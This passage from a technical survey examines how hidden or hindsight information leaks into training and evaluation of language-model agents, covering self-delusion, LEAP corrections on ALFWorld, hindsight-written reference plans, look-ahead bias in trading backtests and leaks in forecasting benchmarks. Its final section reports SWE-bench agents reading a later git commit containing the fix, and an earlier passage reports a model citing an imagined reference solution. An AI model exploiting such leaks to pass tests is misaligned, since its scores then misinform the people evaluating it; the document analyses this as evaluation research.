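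The same happens with the drawers. Suppose the student opens the right drawer, and let R mean that the key is there. If the student reads its own choice as though the teacher had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | chose right) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1.

The correct probability is still 0.3, because the student chose without knowing anything about the key. The record describes the teacher's and student's choices in the same words, but only the teacher's is evidence about the key. Ortega and colleagues express this difference with the do-operator from the theory of causation. P(R | do(chose right)) is the probability of R when something other than the key's position determined the choice. Calculating it means leaving out the factor for how likely the teacher was to make that choice.

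That factor can outweigh the feedback that follows. A second example has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the student plays machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the student also counts its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double even though the student lost. In one of the runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the student played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three such runs, and on the best one in all three runs where it treated its past choices correctly.

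Relying on an earlier choice is an error only if the choice was about a fact that already existed. If a planner names a new folder "Reports", later steps can safely refer to that folder, because the planner's choice determines its name. The bit-string task in *PAST* is similar, since any string of equal bits passes. A student that copied the teacher's finished strings would learn to pick the first bit at random and repeat it, and would always succeed.

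Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel their most recent pending order, and the planner writes "cancel order 178" without having seen the list of orders. In training plans with leaks, such a number was always right, and the later text agreed with it. For example, the next step might be to open order 178 and confirm that its status had changed. The planner is therefore likely to keep treating the number it wrote as correct. If a replanner then receives this plan as part of its input, the invented number looks the same as one the user supplied. The page may show that the latest order is 212, but the replanner's training, like that of an executor trained on leaked plans, gave it no reason to check the number against the page.

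Yang and colleagues give an example of a language model doing something much like this. They had trained the model by on-policy self-distillation. When asked about the mean of a sample of prices, it cited a "reference solution" that was not in its input, and used this imagined document as its source for the sample having nine prices. Later it wrote that the document's answer was "No" and that its own calculation disagreed, then rechecked the calculation.

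Ortega and colleagues assume that a model doesn't distinguish its own text from anyone else's, which is no longer quite true. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had chat models read their own and other models' answers to the same questions. Each model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answer. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Models therefore have some of the information they would need to discount their own guesses. But the experiment measured confidence about how the text continues, and a model can predict the next word confidently and still be wrong about the order.

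### When the history reveals the hidden fact

Many facts stay hidden only for a while. The agent sees the right number as soon as it opens the list of orders, and a student with a memory could from then on act just as the teacher would. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when such a student catches up with the teacher, in a setting where the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode and the history gradually reveals it.

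What the model learns depends on whose behaviour produced the training situations. Off-policy training uses the teacher's recorded runs. On-policy training lets the student act, then uses the actions the teacher would have taken in the situations the student reached. Swamy and colleagues bound the average reward that each kind of student loses over a very long episode. For on-policy training, the bound depends on the error the student still makes late in the episode, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake, so early errors don't affect it. For off-policy training, the bound adds up all the errors from the beginning, and in some problems the student does lose that much.

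They tested this on the five slot machines, varying how often the expert erred and how noisy the feedback was. The on-policy student matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy student matched it in some settings and failed completely in others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it picked a machine at random and stayed with it, and after 2,000 rounds it was right in only one episode in five. The off-policy student did better when the expert made more mistakes. That fits the calculation above, because an unreliable expert's choice is weaker evidence, so the student loses less by mistaking its own choice for the expert's.

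A longer memory can make an off-policy student worse. In a simulated running task, the teacher knew the target speed, while the student learned only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The student performed worse with access to the last five steps, which should have helped it find the target speed but also gave it more of its own actions to repeat. The on-policy student's performance did not decline sharply.

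Training on a fixed set of annotated plans is off-policy, so a planner gets the weaker guarantee. But web pages are often much more informative than a slot machine. A list of orders, for example, shows which is the latest, and Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible when observations are that clear. A replanner that reads the page could therefore recover from an invented number in a single step, but a planner that writes its entire plan at the start can't, because it finishes the plan before seeing the page.

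The agent also has to be able to recover from its mistakes. If it opens the wrong order, it can go back, but if it cancels that order, it may not be able to undo the cancellation. Some hidden facts also change too quickly for the history to help, such as which of several couriers is free. According to *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), *Causal Imitation Learning* extends the bounds to facts that vary during an episode, but Swamy and colleagues note that a fact that affects only a single step leaves the student nothing to learn from.

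*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) presents a trade-off between copying an informed expert and learning by trial and error without the hidden facts. Copying takes less computation, but it can fail in the ways described here.

### Plans that succeeded by luck

A student can also learn from information that neither it nor any teacher had, if someone selects the training runs by how they turned out. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies models that learn to predict which action an agent took, given the result it later achieved. To use such a model, a developer asks for a good result and carries out the predicted action.

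Their example has three actions, which the recorded agents chose equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but it never gives exactly 1. Among the runs that received 1, two-thirds took the first action and one-third took the second and won. A model that copies these runs takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, when it could have received 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

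Paster and colleagues prove that this method is reliable exactly when each action leads to each next state with the same probability in the runs selected by their result as in all runs. The gamble does not meet this condition because it always wins in the selected runs.

The same arithmetic applies to a filter that keeps only successful web tasks. Suppose a user wants the cheapest raincoat. In half of 1,000 runs, the agent sorts the results by price and always finds it. In the other half, the agent takes the first result, which is the cheapest one time in five. The filter keeps all 500 runs with sorting and 100 without. A planner that copies these 600 runs will take the first result one time in six and succeed in 87% of tasks. Copying all 1,000 runs would give 60%, so the filter helps, but sorting every time would give 100%. An annotator who explains the 100 lucky runs in hindsight has no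 reason to mark them as lucky.

### From the theorems to language-model planners

The averaging theorem holds for a student that can represent the average and minimizes the loss over unlimited data. But a planner trains on a few thousand plans, and it can lower its loss further by memorizing the names in them. Yang and colleagues split each training update into a component towards the average and a component towards the hidden fact of that example. The second component cancels out over all possible hidden facts, but it may not cancel out over the order in which they appear in a real training run. In their experiment, accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while references to the unseen solution increased steadily over 100 steps.

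Their student trained on its own attempts at mathematical and visual problems. A planner that repeatedly trains on the same leaked plans can memorize them even more directly, though this is an inference from their analysis and they did not test it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment closer to ordinary planner training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct answers to mathematics problems. In one version the model had written the answers unaided, and in the other it had written them with the solution in view. Before training, the model scored 54.8% on the AIME 2024 competition. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score slightly, to 51.0%, while training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%.

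Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of expressed doubt. In a separate comparison on 100 problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared about 183 times per unaided answer and 9 times per answer written with the full solution. Like the teacher that never looks, a writer who has the solution doesn't need to try a path and abandon it. However, the guided answers were also about six times shorter, so the loss of working steps could also explain the drop. Nor is the harm universal. In chemistry, a related method shortened the answers and improved the scores, and Robert and Qader report a case in which the same privileged information harmed models that reason at length but helped models that had learned only to follow instructions.

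Leakage may harm larger models less when they can work out the hidden information themselves, which is possible for the solution to a mathematics problem but not for an order number. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems partway and had a model finish them with or without the reference solution. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was right 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. With 4 billion parameters, the gap was 17 points, compared with 40 for the smaller model.

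Studies of factual questions give some evidence that training a model on facts it doesn't know also affects its answers about other things. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* varied how many of the training answers were new to the model.

These experiments (2024) showed that models learn new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know. As a model eventually learns the new facts, its tendency to give false answers rises linearly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists similar findings for long-form writing and for the individual claims in instruction data.

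There are two explanations for this, with different implications for planners. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar examples in training. If that is the cause, a planner trained on plans containing order numbers it could not have known will tend to invent a number whenever one is missing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead finds that a main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts with similar representations, and the model forgets more when they overlap more. In that case, leaked names might damage what the planner knows about similar names without giving it a general habit of guessing.

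Neither account comes from an experiment on plans. In these studies, a new fact has the same answer every time, so a model can learn it, however slowly, whereas a leaked order number is true of only one episode.

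## How much does leaked information cost an agent?

Choudhury and Sodhi trained five versions of one agent on corrections from a teacher that knew hidden facts about a game. They told the teacher to use more of those facts for each successive version. The agent's success rate was 65.7% before this training. It rose to about 91% when the teacher used the facts in moderation and fell to 5.22% when the teacher used them freely. The agent writes a reason and an action at every step rather than a plan for the whole task, but corrections can leak hidden facts in the same way that hindsight plans do.

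### Correcting the student's own attempts

The method is LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege). It extends DAgger, an older on-policy training method in which a teacher corrects the student. Correcting the student can be harder than doing the task well. For example, if the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the teacher has to take it out before continuing with the task. Such corrections are easier when the teacher has information that is hidden from the student.

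On the household game ALFWorld, LEAP works as follows:

1. The student, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trains on demonstrations from 3,257 games. GPT-4o supplies a reason for each demonstrated action, under an instruction to use only what the player had seen by then.
2. The student plays the training games, with a limit of 30 actions per game.
3. For each failed game, GPT-4o receives the student's full record and the hidden state: the objects needed, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions. It writes an improved reason and action for every step, taking the student's earlier steps as given.
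4. The student trains on these corrections together with all the earlier data, and the cycle returns to step 2.

As in the earlier kettle example, the teacher has to give common-sense reasons and keep the hidden state out of them.

On 134 test games unlike those in training, the student scored 65.7% after the demonstrations, then 91.0%, 83.6% and 91.8% after the first, second and third rounds of corrections. GPT-4o playing without the hidden state also scored 65.7%. These were strong results in 2024, but *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 95% on ALFWorld with a model half the student's size. The LEAP results are still useful for comparing different kinds of correction.

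### The realizability gap and the bound

Choudhury and Sodhi also prove a guarantee for students trained this way. It depends on the realizability gap, which measures how far the teacher's choices are from anything a student could learn to choose:

ε = max over p of (1/T) Σₜ E‖q(a|s) − p*(a|h)‖₁.

T is the number of steps, s is the full state that the teacher sees, h is the student's history, and a is an action together with its reason. The teacher chooses a with probability q(a|s), and the best student that has only the history chooses it with probability p*(a|h). The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all choices, which is 0 if teacher and student behave identically and 2 if they have no choice in common. E averages over the situations a student gets into, and the maximum is over students p, selecting the one whose situations make the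 gap largest.

In the earlier example of eight equally likely search results, the two sets of probabilities differ by 7/8 for the right result and by 1/8 for each of the other seven, so the gap at that step is 1.75. A teacher that recommends comparing the results first has a gap of 0.

With J for the total reward in an episode, the guarantee is that at least one of the students from N rounds satisfies

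J(p)/T ≥ J(q)/T − K(ε + γ).

J(q)/T is the teacher's average reward per step, so a better-informed teacher raises the guarantee. K is the recoverability coefficient, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is high where mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong order, are hard to undo. The last term, γ, is the average regret, or how far training still falls short of the best student for the situations collected so far. More rounds reduce γ but leave ε unchanged.

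The proof adds up how much worse the student's choice is than the teacher's at each step the student takes. Each choice can be worse by at most K, and the distance between the student's and teacher's action probabilities limits how often their choices differ. DAgger guarantees that training brings this distance to within γ of the best student's.

Choudhury and Sodhi balance the teacher's knowledge against the gap by defining a constrained teacher. It stays as close as possible to the informed teacher while keeping its KL divergence from a teacher that sees only the history to at most δ. The gap is then at most √(2δ), with δ in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). At δ = 0, the student can reproduce every correction, but the hidden information has no influence. Raising δ improves the corrections and widens the gap, so an intermediate δ should give the best guarantee.

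This predicts a peak, but the bound is too loose to tell us much about the peak's height or how steep the fall will be. Suppose that winning a 30-step game earns 1 point, so a perfect teacher averages 1/30 of a point per step. If one bad action can lose the game, K is 1, and the guarantee falls below zero as soon as ε exceeds 1/30. A student could still do well with a larger ε, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

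### Five teachers

Computing the constrained teacher exactly requires its probabilities, which GPT-4o did not provide, so Choudhury and Sodhi approximated it through the wording of the prompt. Their central experiment used five prompts. The second told the teacher to use the hidden state "sparingly", and the fourth told it to "feel free to include information from the privileged state". With each prompt, the teacher corrected the same starting student for one round on ALFWorld.

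In one of the training games, the task was to put two kettles in a cabinet. The kettles were on stove burners 3 and 4.

| Teacher | Reason in the correction | Corrected action | Student's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no hidden information | Kettles are more common in places like cabinets or countertops | Go to cabinet 1 | 73.1% |
| Third, the normal LEAP prompt | Kettles are more likely on stove burners or countertops | Go to stove burner 4 | 91.0% |
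| Fifth, all hidden information | Stove burner 4 contains the kettle | Go to stove burner 4 | 5.22% |

The starting student won 88 of the 134 test games. The students of the first, third and fifth teachers won 98, 122 and 7. Chance could explain the gain from 88 to 98, but not the other two changes. Success rose and then fell sharply, as the theory predicts.

The third and fifth teachers chose the same action in this example and differ only in their reasons. Both leaked information, by the definition in bits, because no general fact about kettles distinguishes burner 4 from the other burners. But a student can learn from the third teacher's sentence to try the stove burners and, if they are empty, use the same kind of reasoning to try the countertops next.

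The fifth teacher's student learns to state where an object is before it has looked. At test time it has no basis for the location, and it may then treat its own statement as fact, like the planner that invents an order number. The student won only 7 games even though 30 actions gave it time to look elsewhere after a wrong first guess, so it must have failed to recover from nearly every wrong guess.

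### Other explanations for the collapse

The experiment shows that changing the teacher's prompt can ruin an agent that was working reasonably well, but leaked facts may not have caused all the damage. The prompts set how much the teacher was told to reveal, which may differ from how much it revealed, and they may also have changed other things. A teacher that states locations outright has no reason to mention alternatives or explain how to search, so its student also sees fewer examples of searching.

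The corrected actions may have become worse too. Zou and colleagues put recorded solutions to ALFWorld tasks in the prompts of three smaller models. When the solutions included both actions and observations, the models tried the final action first in 52% to 73% of games, for example putting down an object they had not yet picked up. GPT-4o may not have made this mistake, because it is a stronger model and had to choose from a list of allowed actions, but it was shown an efficient sequence of actions.

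An agent's success rate can also fall sharply when no fact about its task has leaked. In another of Zou and colleagues' tests, the teacher received a record from a different benchmark, and the student's success on ALFWorld fell from 10.4% to 5.4%. A very low score is therefore weak evidence of leakage. A cleaner version of the LEAP experiment would keep the corrected actions fixed, vary only the reasons, and count the hidden facts in each set of reasons.

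The experiment also covers only one game, one 8-billion-parameter student and one round of training. ALFWorld is a game about finding things, so locations are the facts that matter most, and a leak might do less harm in a task with less searching. The drop from 91.0% to 83.6% between two ordinary rounds of LEAP suggests that differences of several points are weak evidence, but the fall to 5.22% is far larger than that.

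Keeping hidden facts out of the wording was not enough either. Choudhury and Sodhi also had the informed teacher play the games itself, under the same instruction not to reveal what it knew, and trained a student on its successful games. This student won 42.5% of the test games, compared with 65.7% for the student trained on the original demonstrations. When it won, it took 8.4 actions on average, compared with 12.7 for the other student. Choudhury and Sodhi explain that it had never seen a failed search, so it repeatedly visited the same places or imagined objects that were not there. Hindsight plans from successful runs are more like these games than like LEAP's corrections, although the agents in those runs usually had to search.

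### Gains from information the teacher keeps to itself

In ALFWorld, the first teacher's corrections, made without hidden information, raised success by about 7 points, while the third teacher's corrections, which used it discreetly, raised success by 25 points. A stronger teacher was not essential. When Llama 3 corrected its own games with access to the hidden state, its success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%, the same final score as with GPT-4o.

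LEAP also improved agents on two other benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, and a partial match earns partial credit. The teacher had access to the required attributes, options and price, and the name of a suitable product. Two rounds of training raised the student's score from 29.4 to 61.8 out of 100, above GPT-4o's 58.4. The original student kept paging through results after finding a good product, but the trained student learned when to go back and when to buy.

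On InterCode Bash, where the agent performs file operations by typing commands, the teacher knew the correct command. One round raised a 70-billion-parameter student's score from 60.3% to 71.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's 71.3%. An 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 41.4% to 49.9%.

These gains show that a student can improve when its teacher uses hidden information, but they don't show how much the information contributed, because neither benchmark had a teacher without it for comparison. On WebShop, the prompt also contained general advice, such as buying an imperfect product instead of running out of time, which could have helped on its own. The teacher's strength also mattered more there. When Llama 3 corrected itself, its score reached only 39.8 after two rounds.

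### Later experiments on agents

Zou and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with 16 kinds of hidden information, three student models and three benchmarks. They used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher only scores what the student writes and doesn't supply corrections. Their comparison therefore varies what the teacher sees, while Choudhury and Sodhi's varies what the teacher writes for the student to copy.

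The table gives the success rates of two 4-billion-parameter student models, one of which reasons at length before it acts. The hidden information came from successful runs by a stronger model. In τ²-retail, the agent handles orders for a shop's customers.

| What the teacher saw | Standard student, ALFWorld | Standard student, τ²-retail | Reasoning student, ALFWorld | Reasoning student, τ²-retail |
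|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 10.4 | 36.7 | 47.0 | 62.6 |
| Summary of the run | 68.2 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 62.4 |
| Strategies and likely mistakes | 70.4 | 44.2 | 87.8 | 66.1 |
| Actions | 71.7 | 44.2 | 78.8 | 61.9 |
| Actions and observations | 86.9 | 44.5 | 92.1 | 46.9 |
| Actions, observations and reasoning | 87.9 | 49.1 | 91.0 | 51.5 |

For the standard student, more detail generally helped, and performance did not peak at a middle level of detail as it did in LEAP. The reasoning student also gained from detailed records on ALFWorld, but on τ²-retail they lowered its score by up to 16 points. Zou and colleagues suggest that this student could already do most of the τ²-retail tasks, since it solved 89% of them at least once in four attempts, and that the records interfered with its own approach. Each trained score is an average over the student's best three consecutive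 checkpoints, which makes training look somewhat better than it would at a fixed stopping point.

Another experiment used a fact that no student could infer. In a modified ALFWorld, finishing a task revealed a key, and only the key counted towards the score. An untrained model with the key in its prompt succeeded 98.1% of the time. A student trained by a teacher that saw only the key scored exactly the same as before training. When the teacher saw a full record of the task, changing the key at the end from right to wrong made almost no difference to the student's score. Replacing the record with one from a different task, while keeping the right key, nearly halved the score, to 45.0%.

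The key did no harm here, whereas revealed locations may have badly damaged LEAP's fifth student. A likely reason is that the teacher in self-distillation can only make the student's own words more or less probable, and a student that doesn't know the key will almost never write it. Fine-tuning on a written correction or a leaked plan instead trains the student to produce the leaked fact itself.

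Leaked information can lower an agent's success rate even when the teacher only scores the student's actions. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a complete successful run by another model at every turn. Training lowered the success rate by 4.7 points, to 22.5%, on τ-bench retail, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, and by 4.4 points, to 17.4%, on WebShop. They conclude that the teacher rewarded the student for matching the other run's actions even where they did not suit the student's situation. Each result comes from a single training run, but success fell on all three benchmarks they tried and with both model sizes.

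These results are hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' table, in which a full record helped on a very similar benchmark. Both teams used the same 4-billion-parameter model, but they differed in the loss function, the length of training and the source of the demonstrations, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered. So the same kind of hidden information can help or harm the same model, depending on details of the training.

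Liu and colleagues did better with a teacher that saw a short diagnosis of each turn. A model wrote the diagnoses after reading the whole run, but the teacher did not see the later actions. Success rose to 34.9% on τ-bench retail and 68.8% on WebShop. *DOPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside agent tasks, comparing five kinds of hidden information for language models. Results were worse when the teacher saw only the final answer than when it saw nothing, and best when it saw hints about the steps without the detailed working. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also varies how detailed the hidden information is, for agents that use software tools.

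In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher four kinds of information: the actual future of the student's own run, examples from related tasks, general lessons and a reflection on each turn. Training with all four together improved the agents by up to 59.7% relative to where they started.

None of these later experiments repeats the five-teacher test on written plans. In the closest one, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a student directly on corrected actions that a model wrote in hindsight. One of them checked 75 of the model's hints by hand and found 17.3% incorrect, a category that included hints relying on information from later turns. The fine-tuned student still improved, from 27.2% to 29.1% on τ-bench retail and from 21.8% to 46.7% on WebShop. Occasional leaks in otherwise useful targets therefore need not cause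 a fall as severe as the one to 5.22%. However, the student did worse than the one whose teacher used the same hints only for scoring.

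## How does hindsight distort evaluation?

One way to test a planner with little effort is to compare its plans with stored reference plans instead of carrying them out. If annotators wrote the references in hindsight, the test contains the same leaks as the training data. A planner can then gain points for a lucky guess and lose points for gathering information before it chooses.

### Reference plans written in hindsight

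Suppose a user wants the cheapest folding umbrella in an online shop, and a search returns ten results in no helpful order. The annotator knows the right umbrella was the seventh result, so the reference plan is: search for umbrellas, open result 7, add it to the basket. One planner writes the same steps but picks the result number at random. Another writes "inspect the results and open the cheapest one that folds" as its middle step.

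If the test requires an exact match, the guessing planner scores 10% and the careful one scores zero. But on the real site, the guessing planner would buy the right umbrella one time in ten and the careful one nearly every time. Giving one point for each matching step narrows the gap in test scores, but the guessing planner still scores higher. It averages 70%, because its first and last steps always match, and the careful planner gets 67%.

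Developers also score planners by the probability they give to the reference plan, using the same log loss that training minimizes. A planner that guesses evenly among the ten results has a loss of 3.3 bits on the middle step, while a careful planner that would write "open result 7" only once in a thousand attempts has a loss of about 10 bits. A developer who saves several versions of a planner during training and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out leaked plans will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

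*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, shows how hard it is to score reasoning against hindsight. It gave agents questions about past events and a simulated date from which to forecast the answer. Some agents also drew a graph of the events they expected to matter. A model that knew the outcome built its own graph, and the agent's score was the share of the five most influential events in that graph that the agent had also identified.

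Agents recovered 9.8% of the influential events in the references when they forecast from the middle of a question's time window, and 14.4% when they forecast from the day before the answer became known. Some of these events had probably not happened by the earlier date, so a low score can reflect the timing of the forecast as well as poor reasoning. The references also contained errors. Human reviewers accepted 336 of 492 events and rejected 113 as invented, wrongly dated or unsupported by the cited article. Chi and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of agreement with hindsight, not as proof that the reasoning was valid.

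Their score for sources has a similar weakness. It counts a cited article as relevant only if the article is in the evidence collected after the outcome. Among agents that searched and drew graphs, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts were relevant by this measure, compared with 48.0% behind incorrect ones. Better sources may well have led to better forecasts, but the scoring method could also contribute to the gap. An agent that expects the wrong outcome will tend to cite developments that later came to nothing, and someone explaining the outcome afterwards has less reason to collect articles about those developments.

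### Annotated steps in the prompt

Some tests score one step at a time. The model receives the recorded history, including the annotator's earlier plan, and has to produce the next step. If that plan contains a leaked order number, the leak is in the input rather than the target, and the model can copy the number without having to find it.

The same thing happens within a single plan when a test gives the planner the correct earlier words before it predicts each next word. Suppose a plan mentions an order number five times, and ten orders are equally likely. The planner gets the first mention right one time in ten. It gets the other four right every time, because the correct number is already in the text it was given. Its average accuracy across the five mentions is therefore 82%. If it wrote the plan on its own, it would repeat its first guess, and all five mentions would be wrong in nine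 plans out of ten.

An executor's score can be just as misleading. An executor that copies the number from the plan scores 100% with annotated plans and 10% with the planner's own. Another executor reads the list of orders and ignores any number that conflicts with it. It makes a mistake in 5% of tasks, so it scores 95% with either kind of plan. The test with annotated plans ranks the copying executor first, although the other is far better in use.

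These numbers are hypothetical, and with real executors the planner's ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step, would also contribute to the gap. Erdogan and colleagues' success rates do not have this problem, because each executor worked from plans written by the planner being tested.

A score with annotated plans can still serve as an upper limit, because it indicates how well the executor does when the plan is always right. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) run tests in which they replace an agent's own estimates with the truth. They call the results "diagnostic upper bounds" and separate them from those of deployable systems.

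### Comparison with an all-knowing agent

Wang and colleagues study agents that remember facts from earlier sessions and have to decide whether to check them before acting. In their example, an agent is about to send a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. Checking the address may be more trouble than an occasional mistake if the parcel contains ordinary documents, but the agent should check first if it contains something valuable.

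An evaluator who compares this agent with one that knows everything can mark it down even when it makes the best choice. Suppose the address is out of date in 10% of cases. The agent loses 1 point for a check, which always reveals the right address, and 5 points for sending documents to the wrong place. Sending them unchecked loses 0.5 points on average, so it is better than checking, which always loses 1. An all-knowing agent loses nothing, because it always has the right address without checking.

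Regret is an agent's extra loss relative to some reference. Sending the documents unchecked has a regret of 0.5 points relative to the all-knowing agent, even though nobody with the same information could do better. An agent that always checks has a regret of 1 point. Half of that is unavoidable, and the other half comes from a bad decision.

The all-knowing reference makes every agent look worse than it is, but by the same amount on the same tasks, so their ranking by average loss doesn't change. Scoring agents by how often their actions match the reference's can change the ranking. If misdelivering a valuable item loses 50 points and happens to 10% of unchecked items, sending one unchecked loses 5 points on average, while checking loses 1. The all-knowing agent sends every item without checking, so an agent that never checks matches it in 90% of cases, while an agent that always checks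 never matches it despite losing fewer points on average.

Wang and colleagues therefore use two references for different purposes. They test agents in ToolSandbox, a simulation of tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. After the agent has stored some facts, they change the simulated world in some copies of a task but not in others. Until the agent makes its first check, it can't distinguish a copy in which a contact's number has changed from an unchanged copy, so it has to act the same way in both. Their perfect-information oracle has access to the changes. They use it to audit the tasks and to score how well a system identifies the facts that an action depends on, but not to judge decisions.

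For judging decisions they use an exact planner with the same information as the agent. It finds the lowest expected loss by working through every possible sequence of checks:

V(b,B,Q) = min{ S(b), min over q of [λC(q) + E V(b′, B − C(q), Q without q)] }.

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, B is its remaining budget, and Q is the set of checks it has not used. S(b) is the expected loss if the agent stops now, either by acting or by declining to act. It may not act when the estimated risk is too high. Each check q that fits the budget has a cost C(q), which λ converts into the same units as the other losses. E averages over the check's possible results, and b′ is the agent's beliefs after each result. The formula does not include the hidden truth.

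The table gives results from 2,000 cases that Wang and colleagues designed to need several checks. The total combines the loss from decisions with a weighted penalty for checking.

| Policy | Harmful actions | Average cost of checks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act without checking | 14.20% | 0 | 0.6824 |
| Always check | 0.55% | 14.250 | 0.8903 |
| Choose the most useful check each time | 1.20% | 4.007 | 0.4236 |
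| Exact planner | 1.70% | 2.547 | 0.3805 |

The exact planner has zero regret by definition, yet it caused harm in 34 cases, compared with 11 for the policy that always checks. An evaluator who counted each harmful action as a wrong decision would find 34 mistakes, even though each decision was correct given the information and the costs.

This reference can also be too lenient. The exact planner uses the agent's own estimates of how likely each memory is to be wrong, so if those estimates are poor, the planner and the agent will make the same bad choice and the agent's regret will still be zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner is exact only within their model of the problem. Checking the accuracy of the estimates requires a separate test.

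### Forecasting questions with known answers

Hindsight can be in the test environment as well as in the reference or the prompt. An agent may find information there from after the time it is supposed to decide. This normally raises the score, because the agent can look up what it should have had to predict or work out.

WorldReasoner, a benchmark by Chi and colleagues, has 345 questions whose answers are now known and 14,141 dated articles. When an agent searches the articles, a filter hides any published after the simulated date. The agent cannot search the live web, where it might find the answer. Because the collection is fixed, another agent can later answer the same question with the same evidence.

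With this filter, six models that could search were right 68.8% of the time on average when they forecast from the middle of the time window. With the live web, agents were right 88.8% of the time. Some of the difference could come from legitimate evidence, because the live web also has more articles from before the forecast date. The filter works by the day, and Chi and colleagues warn that it can miss a leak from later the same day.

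A date filter cannot remove what a model learned in training. Chi and colleagues therefore exclude a question for any model whose training data extends past the question's opening date. Without search or other tools, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2% of all 120 questions in the comparison, but only 52.7% of the 55 that remained after exclusion. These figures imply that it correctly answered about 83% of the 65 excluded questions. It may have done better on those because it had read about the outcomes in training, because the questions were easier, or both.

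### Look-ahead bias in trading tests

Look-ahead bias is the use of future information in a test on past data. Investors know it from backtests, which replay old market prices to estimate what a trading strategy would have earned. A small timing error can make a backtest show a profit that the strategy would not have made.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows this distortion with a simple trading rule. It buys a share for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and bets against the share after a bad report. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 closing price, and the strategy "buys" at a price from before the news.

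When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.320% per trade on data from 2026. When Wang instead used the publication time and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn 1.03% each with date matching, but lost 0.083% each with publication times.

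Language-model agents did not benefit from the same leak. In 18 runs, Wang gave two models the evening headlines early and compared each run with an otherwise matching one. The orders still went through at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. Returns with the early headlines were 1.4 percentage points lower on average (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9). Even when Wang measured gains from the earlier closing price, the agents showed no clear advantage on shares with evening news. A leak raises a score only if the agent uses it well and the scoring counts the resulting gains.

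Trading agents may also remember how the market moved. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, in two periods when the market rose by nearly the same amount, one before the end of the model's training data and one after. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Memory is a likely cause, but the periods may have differed in ways that the overall market return does not capture, and developers may have tuned the agents on older data.

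Wang also built a check for leaks in the test itself. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the agent's recorded decisions. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay exactly the same. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when it used days on which the agent made a decision, but when it used days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

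### Bug fixes in a project's later history

SWE-bench is a family of tests in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Each task starts from the code as it was before the developers fixed the bug. Programmers usually store such projects with Git, which keeps each saved change as a commit. In some versions of the tests, later commits remained on the machine, including the one with the fix, and an agent could display that fix with an ordinary Git command.

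Programmers normally look through the commit history to find out when a bug appeared. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls this "a perfectly reasonable strategy" and attributes the problem to the benchmark. But a programmer with a new bug has no later commit to find, so the score no longer measures the ability to fix new bugs.

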